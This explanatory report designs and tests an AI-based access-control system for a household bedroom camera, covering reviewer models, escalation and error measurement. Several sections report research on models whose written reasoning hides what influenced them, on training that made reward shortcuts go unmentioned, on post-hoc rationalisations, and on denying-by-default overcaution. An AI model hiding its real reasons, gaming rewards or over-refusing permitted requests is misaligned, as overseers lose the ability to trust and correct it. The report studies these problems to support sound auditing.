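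Stronger reasoning models gained especially little from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues, like Stav and colleagues, suggest this is because such models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for older model families.

Their measure assumes that the first model keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one. An access system must not keep proposing approvals until one is accepted, for the same reason that it has to limit repeated requests. The finding about similar models still applies.

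A reviewer model from a different developer is only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or architecture, and when they are individually accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

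If two models each have an error rate *p*, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 8%, both models would be wrong in 0.6% of cases if their errors were independent, but in 4.8% with ρ = 0.56. The second model would then repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes, so it could catch at most 40%. That is still useful, but agreement between two leading models is much weaker evidence than it appears. Weaker open models made more independent errors, but they were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would raise many false alarms.

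Comparing written responses differs from judging a fall alert, so the correlation could be higher or lower for E3, the household's question about an ordinary explanation. The household can estimate it by running both models on cases its members have already decided and counting how often both are wrong.

### What the household's reviewer should see

For E3, the reviewer needs the criterion and the day's records. It should not get the first model's reasons, which might bias its answer, or the caregiver's arguments. It is probably safest to leave out the first model's finding too, so that the reviewer answers the question afresh and code compares the two findings. No study here tested this arrangement for access decisions, and some of the disagreements will just be random variation.

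Software should copy the records directly to the reviewer instead of passing on the first model's summary. If the first model overlooked the note about the loose fall sensor, its summary would leave the note out, and even an excellent reviewer would make the same mistake.

Removing the records, as Claude Code does with command results, would leave the reviewer with nothing to judge. The household can limit the risk of keeping them by marking the source of each entry. A sensor generates its own log, but a caregiver may have written the afternoon's notes, and that caregiver might be the person now asking to see the bedroom.

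### Which findings to review and what a disagreement triggers

The household's rules have an advantage over a plain choice between allow and deny, because a finding can also be "cannot tell". A disagreement can lead there instead of reversing the first decision:

| First model on E3 | Reviewer on E3 | Finding used |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Met |
| Met | Anything else | Cannot tell |
| Not met | Not met | Not met |
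| Not met | Anything else | Cannot tell |
| Cannot tell | Not needed | Cannot tell |

The second row matters most for privacy. If all three criteria are met and the household's contact doesn't answer, the camera opens without anyone's approval, so a mistaken "met" is the one finding that can expose the bedroom by itself. If the household can make only one extra model call, that call should review this finding.

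Reviewing "not met" findings protects the resident instead. It could catch a case where the first model treated an old sensor test as the explanation for a new alert. As in auto mode's second stage, the review can only loosen the finding, but here loosening it leads to a phone call and never directly to an open camera. The drawback is that the contact gets more calls and may take them less seriously if there are many.

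The reviewer may also fail to answer. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove an action is unsafe. A timeout doesn't prove the action is safe either, so the household's software should treat a missing review as "cannot tell".

A coding agent can often find a safer way to do the job after a denial. Both products therefore return the reason for the block and tell the agent not to work around it. After three denials in a row, Claude Code hands control back to the user and Codex interrupts the task. In Codex, the user can approve one exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse. The household could likewise limit each of its contact's approvals to one request, so that permission to look into the bedroom at 02:15 doesn't also cover a request at 04:00.

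For the request at 02:10, the first model has already answered "cannot tell", so the reviewer doesn't run. If the first model had missed the note about the fall sensor and answered "met", a reviewer that found the note would have kept the camera off unless the contact approved.

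## Whether the written reasons show how the decision was made

A step-by-step prompt leaves a written record of each decision. If the bedroom camera stays off, the family may read that record to check the decision, and the caregiver may ask to see it. Both will probably assume that the written reasons led the model to its answer.

### Plausible, consistent and faithful reasons

Suppose the model answers "cannot tell" to E3, the household's question about an ordinary explanation for the fall alert, and cites the afternoon's note about the loose sensor. This rationale is plausible if it sounds sensible to a reader. It is consistent with the policies if the note exists and E3, as written, supports "cannot tell" on that evidence. Researchers call it faithful if the note led the model to its answer. If the model had instead reacted to spelling mistakes in the caregiver's message and cited the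 note anyway, the rationale would be just as plausible and consistent, but not faithful.

Consistency may be enough for judging a single decision. If the policies and records support keeping the camera off, that was the right decision however the model reached it. Faithfulness matters when someone uses the reasons to predict other decisions. If spelling affects the answers, caregivers who spell badly will be refused more often in close cases, and each refusal will still come with a plausible reason.

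### Planting a cue

Nobody can observe a model's real reasons, so researchers change something in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. In a well-known 2023 test, Turpin and colleagues added a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its written reasoning has left out something that changed the result. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), this happened often.

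Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that influenced it 39% of the time. A later replication, *Lie to Me* (2026), found 74.8% for the same model. The replication used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the two studies. The percentage therefore depends heavily on the set-up, but even at the higher figure, about one in four influenced answers came with no mention of the hint. Rewarding models for correct answers doesn't seem to solve this. According to the summary of Anthropic's results in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), it made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

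The source of a cue matters too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, together with signs of what the user would like to hear. The signs appeared either in the user's message or, in identical words, in the output of a software tool. Let *F* be the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and *V* the share of those in which the reasoning states an intention to tailor the answer. Then

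silent adoption = *F*(1 − *V*).

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those include this in their reasoning, the other 40% are silent adoption, which is 20% of all answers. Silent adoption was higher for tool output in all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The household's sensor log and care notes would probably reach the model in a similar way, so a note that the caregiver "was rude again today" could influence a finding without appearing in the reasons. However, Gema and colleagues tested opinions, not access requests.

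Asking for more openness didn't reliably help. An instruction to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed the gap in silent adoption between tool output and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models silently adopted cues in the user's message more often. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

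Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and rate how far each answer followed the user's preference. When the transcripts included the reasoning, its ratings had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. Removing the reasoning lowered this by less than 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool. An auditor of access decisions may also learn little from reading the reasoning.

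### Influences that nobody planted

Cues can also come from ordinary details of an application. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications, which, like access requests, need a yes or a no. They made paired versions of each application that differed in one attribute, then looked for attributes that shifted the decisions but rarely appeared among the models' stated reasons.

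Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in its reasons in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the model rejected the first, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the second, saying that good credit outweighed the same debt. A reader who saw only one of these rationales would have little reason to object. Two Gemma models favoured formally written loan applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points, usually without mentioning the tone.

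One changed decision proves little, because a model can answer differently on two runs of the same prompt. If *b* of *n* pairs change in favour of one version and *c* in favour of the other, the approval rates differ by

(*b* − *c*) / *n*.

Random variation should produce about as many changes in each direction. Claude Sonnet 4's 3.7-point effect was measured over 2,500 applications, so about 90 more changed one way than the other. A household that gets a few requests a month could not detect an effect of this size in its own log.

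Mentioning an attribute doesn't show whether it affected the decision either. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's likely ethnicity, and in loan decisions it called this irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted such remarks as mentions, so their method could miss cases where an attribute influenced the decision but the model's reasoning explicitly denied it.

### Changing a written step

Planted cues can show what a model's reasoning omits, but not whether the written steps affected the decision. Researchers test that by altering a step and checking whether the decision changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' reasoning or reworded it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that models varied widely in how much their answers depended on the reasoning, and that larger models' reasoning seemed less faithful.

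Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Chain-of-Authorization, their method of training a model to compare permissions before it answers. Their trained version of Qwen3 1.7B refused 0% of requests from users who held the right permission. When they inserted a contradiction into any one of the written steps, such as a conclusion that the permissions didn't match, the model refused 100%.

In this small model, then, the steps steer the outcome even when they contradict a valid permission in the system prompt. This is expected, because every training example with a mismatch ended in a refusal. A model that follows a prompt like LACE's without this training has not learned that fixed link between mismatch and refusal, so it may behave differently.

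The reported test also checked only whether a wrong statement could turn a permitted request into a refusal. For a bedroom camera, it matters more whether a false "permissions match" would give access to someone without permission. A model that depends this strongly on its steps is also only as reliable as those steps, since one wrong statement was enough to overturn a correct decision.

Li and colleagues also looked at the internal states of a trained Llama 3.1 8B. Before the model wrote its steps, the states for permitted and mismatched requests overlapped, and afterwards they formed separate clusters. This fits the idea that the decision forms during the steps, but the later states were measured after the model had written its verdict, so some separation would probably appear anyway.

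Some evidence comes from models without this training. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out, giving either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (propagandists had misused Einstein's name).

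| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| With an absurd reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| With a plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Model gave the absurd reason when asked later | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Model gave the plausible reason when asked later | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

So written reasoning can strongly affect untrained models too. But these lists have no single right answer, and the inserted sentence was an instruction to the model. A model with the household's policies in its prompt might be less likely to follow a false step.

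The effect of the steps also seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer. A model may not need any steps to decide on a request that breaks one obvious ban. If so, the simplest cases could produce the tidiest records but show the least about how the model decided.

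### Asking for an explanation afterwards

The last two rows of the table come from asking the models a follow-up question, such as why they had left out Einstein. The models often gave reasons unrelated to the inserted sentence, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. If the caregiver asks why the system refused her, the household should take the answer from the saved record, because the model would generate a new explanation that may not match what happened.

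A model can also describe its mistakes well and still have poor judgement. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked for an explanation.

DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations. Of the 114 it wrote, 108 opened by thanking the user and 68 used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping". Claude Fable 5 used such words in 18 of 96. But when the models saw the answers without any background, DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and the most confident. It got 23% of its matches right, where guessing would give 33%, with an average confidence of 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with an average confidence of 67%.

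Lee calls this "confession without correction", which slightly overstates the evidence. Every session started afresh, so DeepSeek V4 could not apply what it had written, as Lee acknowledges. The study also used only three texts, and the youngest person wrote the most formal one. The findings are still a good reason not to treat an articulate apology for a wrong refusal as a sign that the next decision will be better.

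### Training on the written reasoning

A developer who finds improper reasons in the log may want to train the model not to write them. A result from Google suggests that such training can hide the problem. The result concerns shortcuts, ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

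If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the pressure on the reasoning probably suppressed them.

If a developer penalised a model for mentioning a caregiver's spelling, the model might also stop mentioning it while the spelling still affected its findings. Google's result concerns training, so it doesn't show that an instruction such as "do not mention spelling" would have the same effect.

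### What an audit can use

An auditor can treat a rationale as a prediction and test it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) does this for thousands of unexpected model behaviours. In one, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but with a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it could return numbers up to 11. If the names were misleading the model, renaming the inputs should fix the error. With the names "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts.

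The auditor can test the note about the loose sensor in the same way, by running E3 perhaps 30 times with the note in the records and 30 times without it. If "cannot tell" is just as common without the note, the note probably didn't lead to the finding. If "cannot tell" is much rarer, the note mattered, though other things may have too.

Examining the model's internal states isn't yet a good substitute. Karvonen and colleagues gave another model the transcripts and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Three tools for interpreting a model's internal states did not improve the predictions.

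Much of the record can be checked without running the model at all, provided that it cites policy numbers and log entries:

| Part of the record | Independent check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Policy or criterion number | Compare it with the household's rules on that date | Whether the model applied it correctly |
| Cited fact | Find the entry in the account, sensor or phone records | Whether the fact influenced the finding |
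| Finding on E3 | Have family members judge the same records | Why the model reached it |
| Combined decision | Run the code again on the saved findings | Nothing, if the findings are right |
| Surrounding reasoning | None that is direct | Whether it describes how the model decided |

Citations need checking because models can invent them. During Lee's own study, an AI tool supplied a made-up quotation as evidence, and a manual check caught it.

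Even a record with accurate citations can omit something that influenced the decision, and paired requests are the best way to find it. The auditor could keep the account, the hour and the logs the same and change only the caregiver's name or the tone of her message. A consistent difference in the findings would reveal an influence that no single rationale mentions. This works only for attributes that someone thinks to vary, and the two versions must not differ in other ways. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate attributes after checking them for such unintended differences.

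The caregiver needs a shorter explanation that she can dispute. If the household's contact doesn't answer, her notice could read: "The bedroom camera is off. Criterion E3 is unresolved because the fall sensor came off the wall today and nobody has confirmed that it is back in place. Call the emergency services if you think the resident is in danger." If she knows that a colleague tested the sensor at 17:00, she can say so, and the software can look for the test in the sensor's log.

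## Testing accuracy and consistency before relying on the decisions

Before letting the system decide anything, the household needs to know how often it wrongly approves requests and how often it wrongly refuses them. Checking a record afterwards can expose one bad decision, but measuring these error rates requires a set of test requests with an agreed right answer to each.

### Deciding what counts as a right answer

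Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, show how much depends on who supplies the right answer. They asked 307 smartphone users to describe their privacy preferences and then to allow or deny requests by apps, for example to read their contacts. The users made 14,682 decisions on 111 tasks. Language models decided the same tasks, and the researchers compared them with three standards:

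- **The user's own choice.** GPT-4o matched it 66% of the time, and 70% when the prompt included the user's description of their preferences.
- **The majority's choice.** GPT-4.1 did best, matching it on 86% of the tasks.
- **A fixed baseline for 12 clear cases.** In six, the user had started something that was impossible without access, so the right answer was "allow". In the other six, the app had no good reason to ask, so it was "deny".

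These standards conflict. GPT-4.1 denied all six requests that should be denied under the baseline, but it agreed with the majority of users on only four, because most users had allowed the other two. Individual users allowed these six unjustified requests 45% of the time.

When Groschupp and colleagues showed users 611 decisions in which GPT-4o had contradicted their own choice, the users accepted the model's choice in 49% of cases and rejected it in 42%. They accepted 60% of the decisions that were stricter than their own, but only 27% of the more permissive ones. The users had just read the model's reasons, however, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model was right or merely persuasive.

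The study also estimates that the model was right 79% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of task. This estimate counts every agreement between user and model as correct. For the six requests that should have been denied, the estimate is 93%, although the model matched the baseline only 87% of the time. The difference comes from decisions in which user and model both wrongly allowed access.

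For P1, P2 and P4, the household can use code to work out the right answers. For E3, the question about an ordinary explanation for the alert, several relatives should each judge every test case on their own, before they see the model's answer. If they disagree, "cannot tell" is probably the right answer.

Someone should also check the finished answer key. τ-bench, a test from 2024, has AI agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policies. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench's airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known faults, such as wrong answers in the key or contradictory policies.

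### Counting both errors

With an answer key, the household can count false allows and false denies separately. LACE's published results don't list these counts, but readers can work them out from the reported metrics. For DeepSeek-V3, Cheng and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.88, a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.85, which imply that about 267 of every 1,000 requests belonged to the "positive" class. The model got 227 of these right and 40 wrong. Of the other 733, it got 653 right and 80 wrong.

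As a check, the rebuilt counts give a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.71, the same as the paper's published figure.

Because the paper doesn't name the positive class, two quite different readings are possible:

| Per 1,000 requests | "Allow" was positive | "Deny" was positive |
|---|---|---|
| False allows | 80 of 733 (11%) | 40 of 267 (15%) |
| False denies | 40 of 267 (15%) | 80 of 733 (11%) |
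| Approvals that were wrong | 80 of 307 (26%) | 40 of 693 (6%) |

Nobody could decide from the published figures whether to trust this system with a camera.

Three of the six models in LACE's test scored below 73%, which a program could get by always giving the more common answer. The precision and recall of one of the three, Gemini 2.0 Flash, imply that 45% of the requests were in the positive class, compared with 25% to 28% for the other five models, although all six supposedly decided the same requests. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

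A test report should give the raw counts for each type of request and the number of escalations. It should also compare the system's results with the best score possible from giving every request the same answer.

### How much a small test can prove

A test measures the error rate on the requests in it, and the true rate may be higher or lower. The range of 9% to 30% given earlier for Anthropic's automated check, which missed about nine of 52 overreaching actions, is a Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible true rates. If *p̂* is the observed share and *n* the number of cases, the range is

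( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

where *z* = 1.96 gives a range that includes the true rate in about 95% of such tests. For 9 misses in 52 cases, it runs from 9% to 30%. The same report's false-deny rate, 0.4% of 10,000 actions, has a range of only about 0.3% to 0.5%. So Anthropic knows very precisely how often its check gets in the way, but only roughly how often it misses something.

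A test without any errors also proves less than it seems to. GPT-4.1 denied all six of the unjustified phone requests, but the Wilson interval for six out of six starts at 61%. In Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, human reviewers confirmed all 60 of the labels in one sample, and the interval still started at 94%. To be 95% sure that the false-allow rate is below 1%, a designer needs about 300 forbidden requests and no false allows, since

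0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Permitted requests don't count towards the 300, however many there are.

Repeating the same requests isn't a substitute for testing new ones either. Li and colleagues tested each model on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If all 10,140 attempts were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points either way. The researchers correctly treated the 20 attempts at each task as a group, which gave a margin of 3.7 points. Similarly, a household that tests 50 rewordings of one fall alert learns mainly how the model handles that alert.

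### Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

Repeated runs do show whether the same request gets the same decision each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat this as a separate property from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, they score its consistency on that task as

(2*p* − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On Princeton's leaderboard *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which uses this measure, an agent that was right 32% of the time scored 0.69, while one that was right 81% of the time scored 0.65. The less accurate agent mostly failed the same tasks repeatedly. Because a system can be consistently wrong, a designer has to measure both accuracy and consistency.

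Rabanser and colleagues also test reworded requests. They divide the accuracy on the new wording by the accuracy on the original and cap the result at 1. This score can hide changes that cancel out. If rewording 100 requests turns ten right decisions wrong and ten wrong decisions right, the score is 1, even though 20 decisions changed. For access decisions, it is better to count the changed decisions.

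τ-bench made a stricter measure popular. Called pass^k, it is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task. If task *i* has a success rate *θᵢ* and there are *M* tasks, then

pass^k = (*θ*₁ᵏ + *θ*₂ᵏ + … + *θ*ᴍᵏ) / *M*.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that, in the original test, GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of the shop tasks on a single run but at only 25% on all eight runs. If every task had been equally difficult, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). It was much higher because GPT-4o could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

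Newer models do far better on τ-bench, often scoring above 80% on a single run, so researchers have made harder tests. In Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, an agent at an invented bank has to find the right procedures among 698 documents. Between March 2026 and Sierra's later update, the best single-run score rose from 25.5% to 37.4%, and the best score for succeeding in all four runs rose from 9.3% to 20.6%. GPT-5.5 led in that update, which doesn't cover the GPT-6 models.

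Li and colleagues' business tasks are closer to authorisation, since some involve deciding whether an employee may have access to an application. Their counts separate the tasks on which a model is reliable from those that depend on luck:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed all 20 times | Failed all 20 times | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
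| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Claude had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. Kimi-K3 passed 94% of the tasks at least once, but that is not very reassuring for access control, where one wrong "allow" is enough to give someone unauthorised access.

These tasks require an agent to carry out a series of steps, so single decisions should be more consistent. In 81% of the failed attempts the study analysed, the agent had changed something and finished normally, so the conversation gave little sign of failure. The household's test should therefore check whether the camera opened as well as what the model wrote.

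Consistency can also differ between types of decision. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), agents working through an analysis had to decide whether to go ahead, divert or stop, which is roughly like allowing, escalating or denying. GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent when the right decision was to go ahead than when it was to stop, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. On the 18 tasks where GLM should have diverted, it was wrong on all three attempts each time. Anyone who relies on a model to escalate should test that ability separately.

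### Voting over repeated answers

If a model's answers vary, software can ask it several times and use the most common answer. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google proposed this for chain-of-thought prompting, under the name "self-consistency". If each run is independently right with probability *p*, a majority of five is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

If a model is right 80% of the time on some request, majority voting raises its accuracy to 94%. But if it is right only 30% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 16%, because the majority is usually wrong.

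Suppose that out of 100 requests, a model always gets 70 right, gets 20 right on 80% of runs, and gets 10 right on only 10% of runs. Its average accuracy is 87%. Voting over five runs raises this to about 89%, because the group of 20 gains nearly three right answers while the group of ten loses about one. More runs don't help with those ten because the model misreads them in much the same way each time. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 failed 106 tasks 20 times each, and GPT-6 Astra failed 147 tasks 20 times each. No amount of voting could have corrected those failures.

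Voting reduces the effect of random differences between runs, but it doesn't correct errors that the runs share. If the prompt leaves out P4, all five runs will ignore it. Correcting such errors requires better information or a reviewer that makes different mistakes.

A simple majority also treats wrongly allowing a request and wrongly refusing one as equally serious. Software could instead require all the runs to agree before it allows a request. If a model wrongly allows a certain forbidden request on 20% of runs, a majority vote of three runs allows it 10% of the time, but a unanimous vote allows it only 0.8% of the time. However, a permitted request that the model allows on 90% of runs gets all three votes only 73% of the time. This may be acceptable if a split vote leads to a phone call instead of a refusal.

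### Removing one step at a time

None of these measures shows which parts of the prompt are useful. To find out, a designer can run the same requests with and without a step and compare the decisions. LACE's test lacks this comparison.

Zhang's study of self-correction is a ready example, because it compares each model's first answers with its answers after a re-check. On the reading test, Llama 3.1 70B's re-check fixed 122 answers and spoiled 159. The answers that stayed right or stayed wrong say nothing about the value of the step, so the comparison rests on the 281 that changed. If a step fixes *b* answers and spoils *c*, then

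*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

Here *z* is −2.2. If the re-check were neutral, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the re-check probably did some harm. A household with 100 test requests has much less evidence. If a step fixed seven decisions and spoiled three, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

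Random variation between runs can also look like an effect of the step. To account for this, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs each task several times under both conditions and applies paired tests, which can also identify which tasks got better or worse. For access decisions, the designer should make the comparison separately for false allows and false denies.

Removing one step at a time can make a useful check look worthless. If both the policy check and the final review catch caregivers whose accounts are under review, the results hardly change when either is missing, but removing both would let those caregivers in. It also helps to start with a bare prompt and add one step at a time.

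Anyone who edits the prompt after seeing the results needs fresh requests for the final test, because the old ones will now overstate the prompt's accuracy. The test also needs repeating whenever the model changes. In the spacecraft test described earlier, a model's errors fell from seven to about one within a month, although its name stayed the same.

### Pairs of requests that differ in one fact

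A model can score well by denying anything that sounds sensitive. Pairs of requests expose this. The designer copies a request, changes one fact and works out whether the decision should change. An auditor looking for bias changes things that shouldn't matter, such as a name. A test of accuracy also needs changes that should matter:

| What changes | Correct effect |
|---|---|
| Living room at 19:55, then at 20:05 | Allow becomes deny |
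| Account in good standing, then under review | The request is denied, even in an emergency |
| One missed call after the alert, then two | E2 changes to "met" |
| The note about the loose sensor, then no note | E3 changes from "cannot tell" to "met" |
| A polite message from the caregiver, then a rude one | Nothing changes |

The model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. A model that always denies would score 50% on single requests like those in the first pair, but it would pass none of the pairs.

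Writing the pairs can also reveal gaps in the policies. P1 allows viewing "from 08:00 to 20:00", so it is unclear whether a request at exactly 20:00 is allowed. The household should settle that before counting the model's answer as an error.

### Setting the threshold for escalation

Once the household has its error rates, it can decide when the system should call someone. As before, let *p* be the probability that the policies permit a request, *A* the cost of a false allow and *D* the cost of a false deny. Let *C* be the cost of a call, including the delay. If the person who answers always decides correctly, the cheapest choice is to

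- allow if *p* > 1 − *C*/*A*,
- deny if *p* < *C*/*D*,
- escalate otherwise.

With *A* = 90, *D* = 10 and *C* = 3, the system should allow a request above 96.7%, deny it below 30% and call someone in between. If *C* were above *AD*/(*A* + *D*), which is 9 here, a call would never be worth making.

*p* is hard to estimate. Software can read the probability the model assigned to "allow", but this isn't always a reliable estimate. In the smartphone study, GPT-4o's probabilities were higher on tasks where more users agreed with its decision (a correlation of 0.51). GPT-4.1's probabilities showed no such relationship, and GPT-5 didn't provide probabilities.

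Groschupp and colleagues recommend a high confidence threshold for allowing and a moderate one for denying. When they required 100% confidence to allow and 50% to deny, GPT-4o decided 64.3% of the requests without a single false allow, judged by the users' own choices. But nearly all of these decisions must have been denials, which cannot produce false allows. The study's other figures imply that without the thresholds, GPT-4o denied about 65% of all requests and about 70% of those denials matched the user's choice, which is almost the same share and accuracy as with the thresholds. In 30% of the cases it decided with the thresholds, the system denied a request that the user would have allowed.

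Agreement between runs is an alternative that works with any model. The designer runs each test request five times, groups the requests by the number of "allow" votes, and counts how many in each group the policies really permit. These numbers are invented:

| "Allow" votes out of five | Requests | Really permitted | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 196 (98%) | Allow |
| 3 or 4 | 40 | 30 (75%) | Escalate |
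| 1 or 2 | 30 | 12 (40%) | Escalate |
| 0 | 130 | 4 (3%) | Deny |

If the system followed the majority every time, it would make 14 false allows and 16 false denies, at a total cost of 1,420. With 70 calls, it makes four errors of each type, and the total cost falls to 610. The true rate for the top row may be below the 96.7% threshold, because the Wilson interval for 196 out of 200 is 95% to 99%.

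The person who answers will sometimes be wrong too, and escalation is worth little if they approve requests without much thought. In the best version of the study by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, people approved 24% of the forbidden requests. If the household's contact does the same, the total cost rises to about 1,215, compared with 820 for denying all 70 unclear requests.

The table's figures also hold only if real requests resemble the test requests. About 40% of the test requests were forbidden, which is useful for counting false allows, but in an ordinary home the share may be nearer 1%. More than 99% of the requests with three or four votes would then be permitted, and the same rule would allow them without a call. That is reasonable when forbidden requests are honest mistakes, but risky if someone is sending them deliberately, because that person's requests won't have the ordinary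 mix of permitted and forbidden.

For the request at 02:10, the stakes are nearly reversed, because a wrong refusal could leave an injured person on the floor. With *D* = 90 and *C* = 3, the system should deny access without a call only if the refusal has less than a 3.3% chance of being wrong. Under the household's current rules, the system denies the request whenever a criterion is "not met". To be 95% sure that such findings are reliable enough, the family would need about 90 of them from realistic test cases, all correct. Until then, the system should call the contact after a "not met" finding on E3 too.
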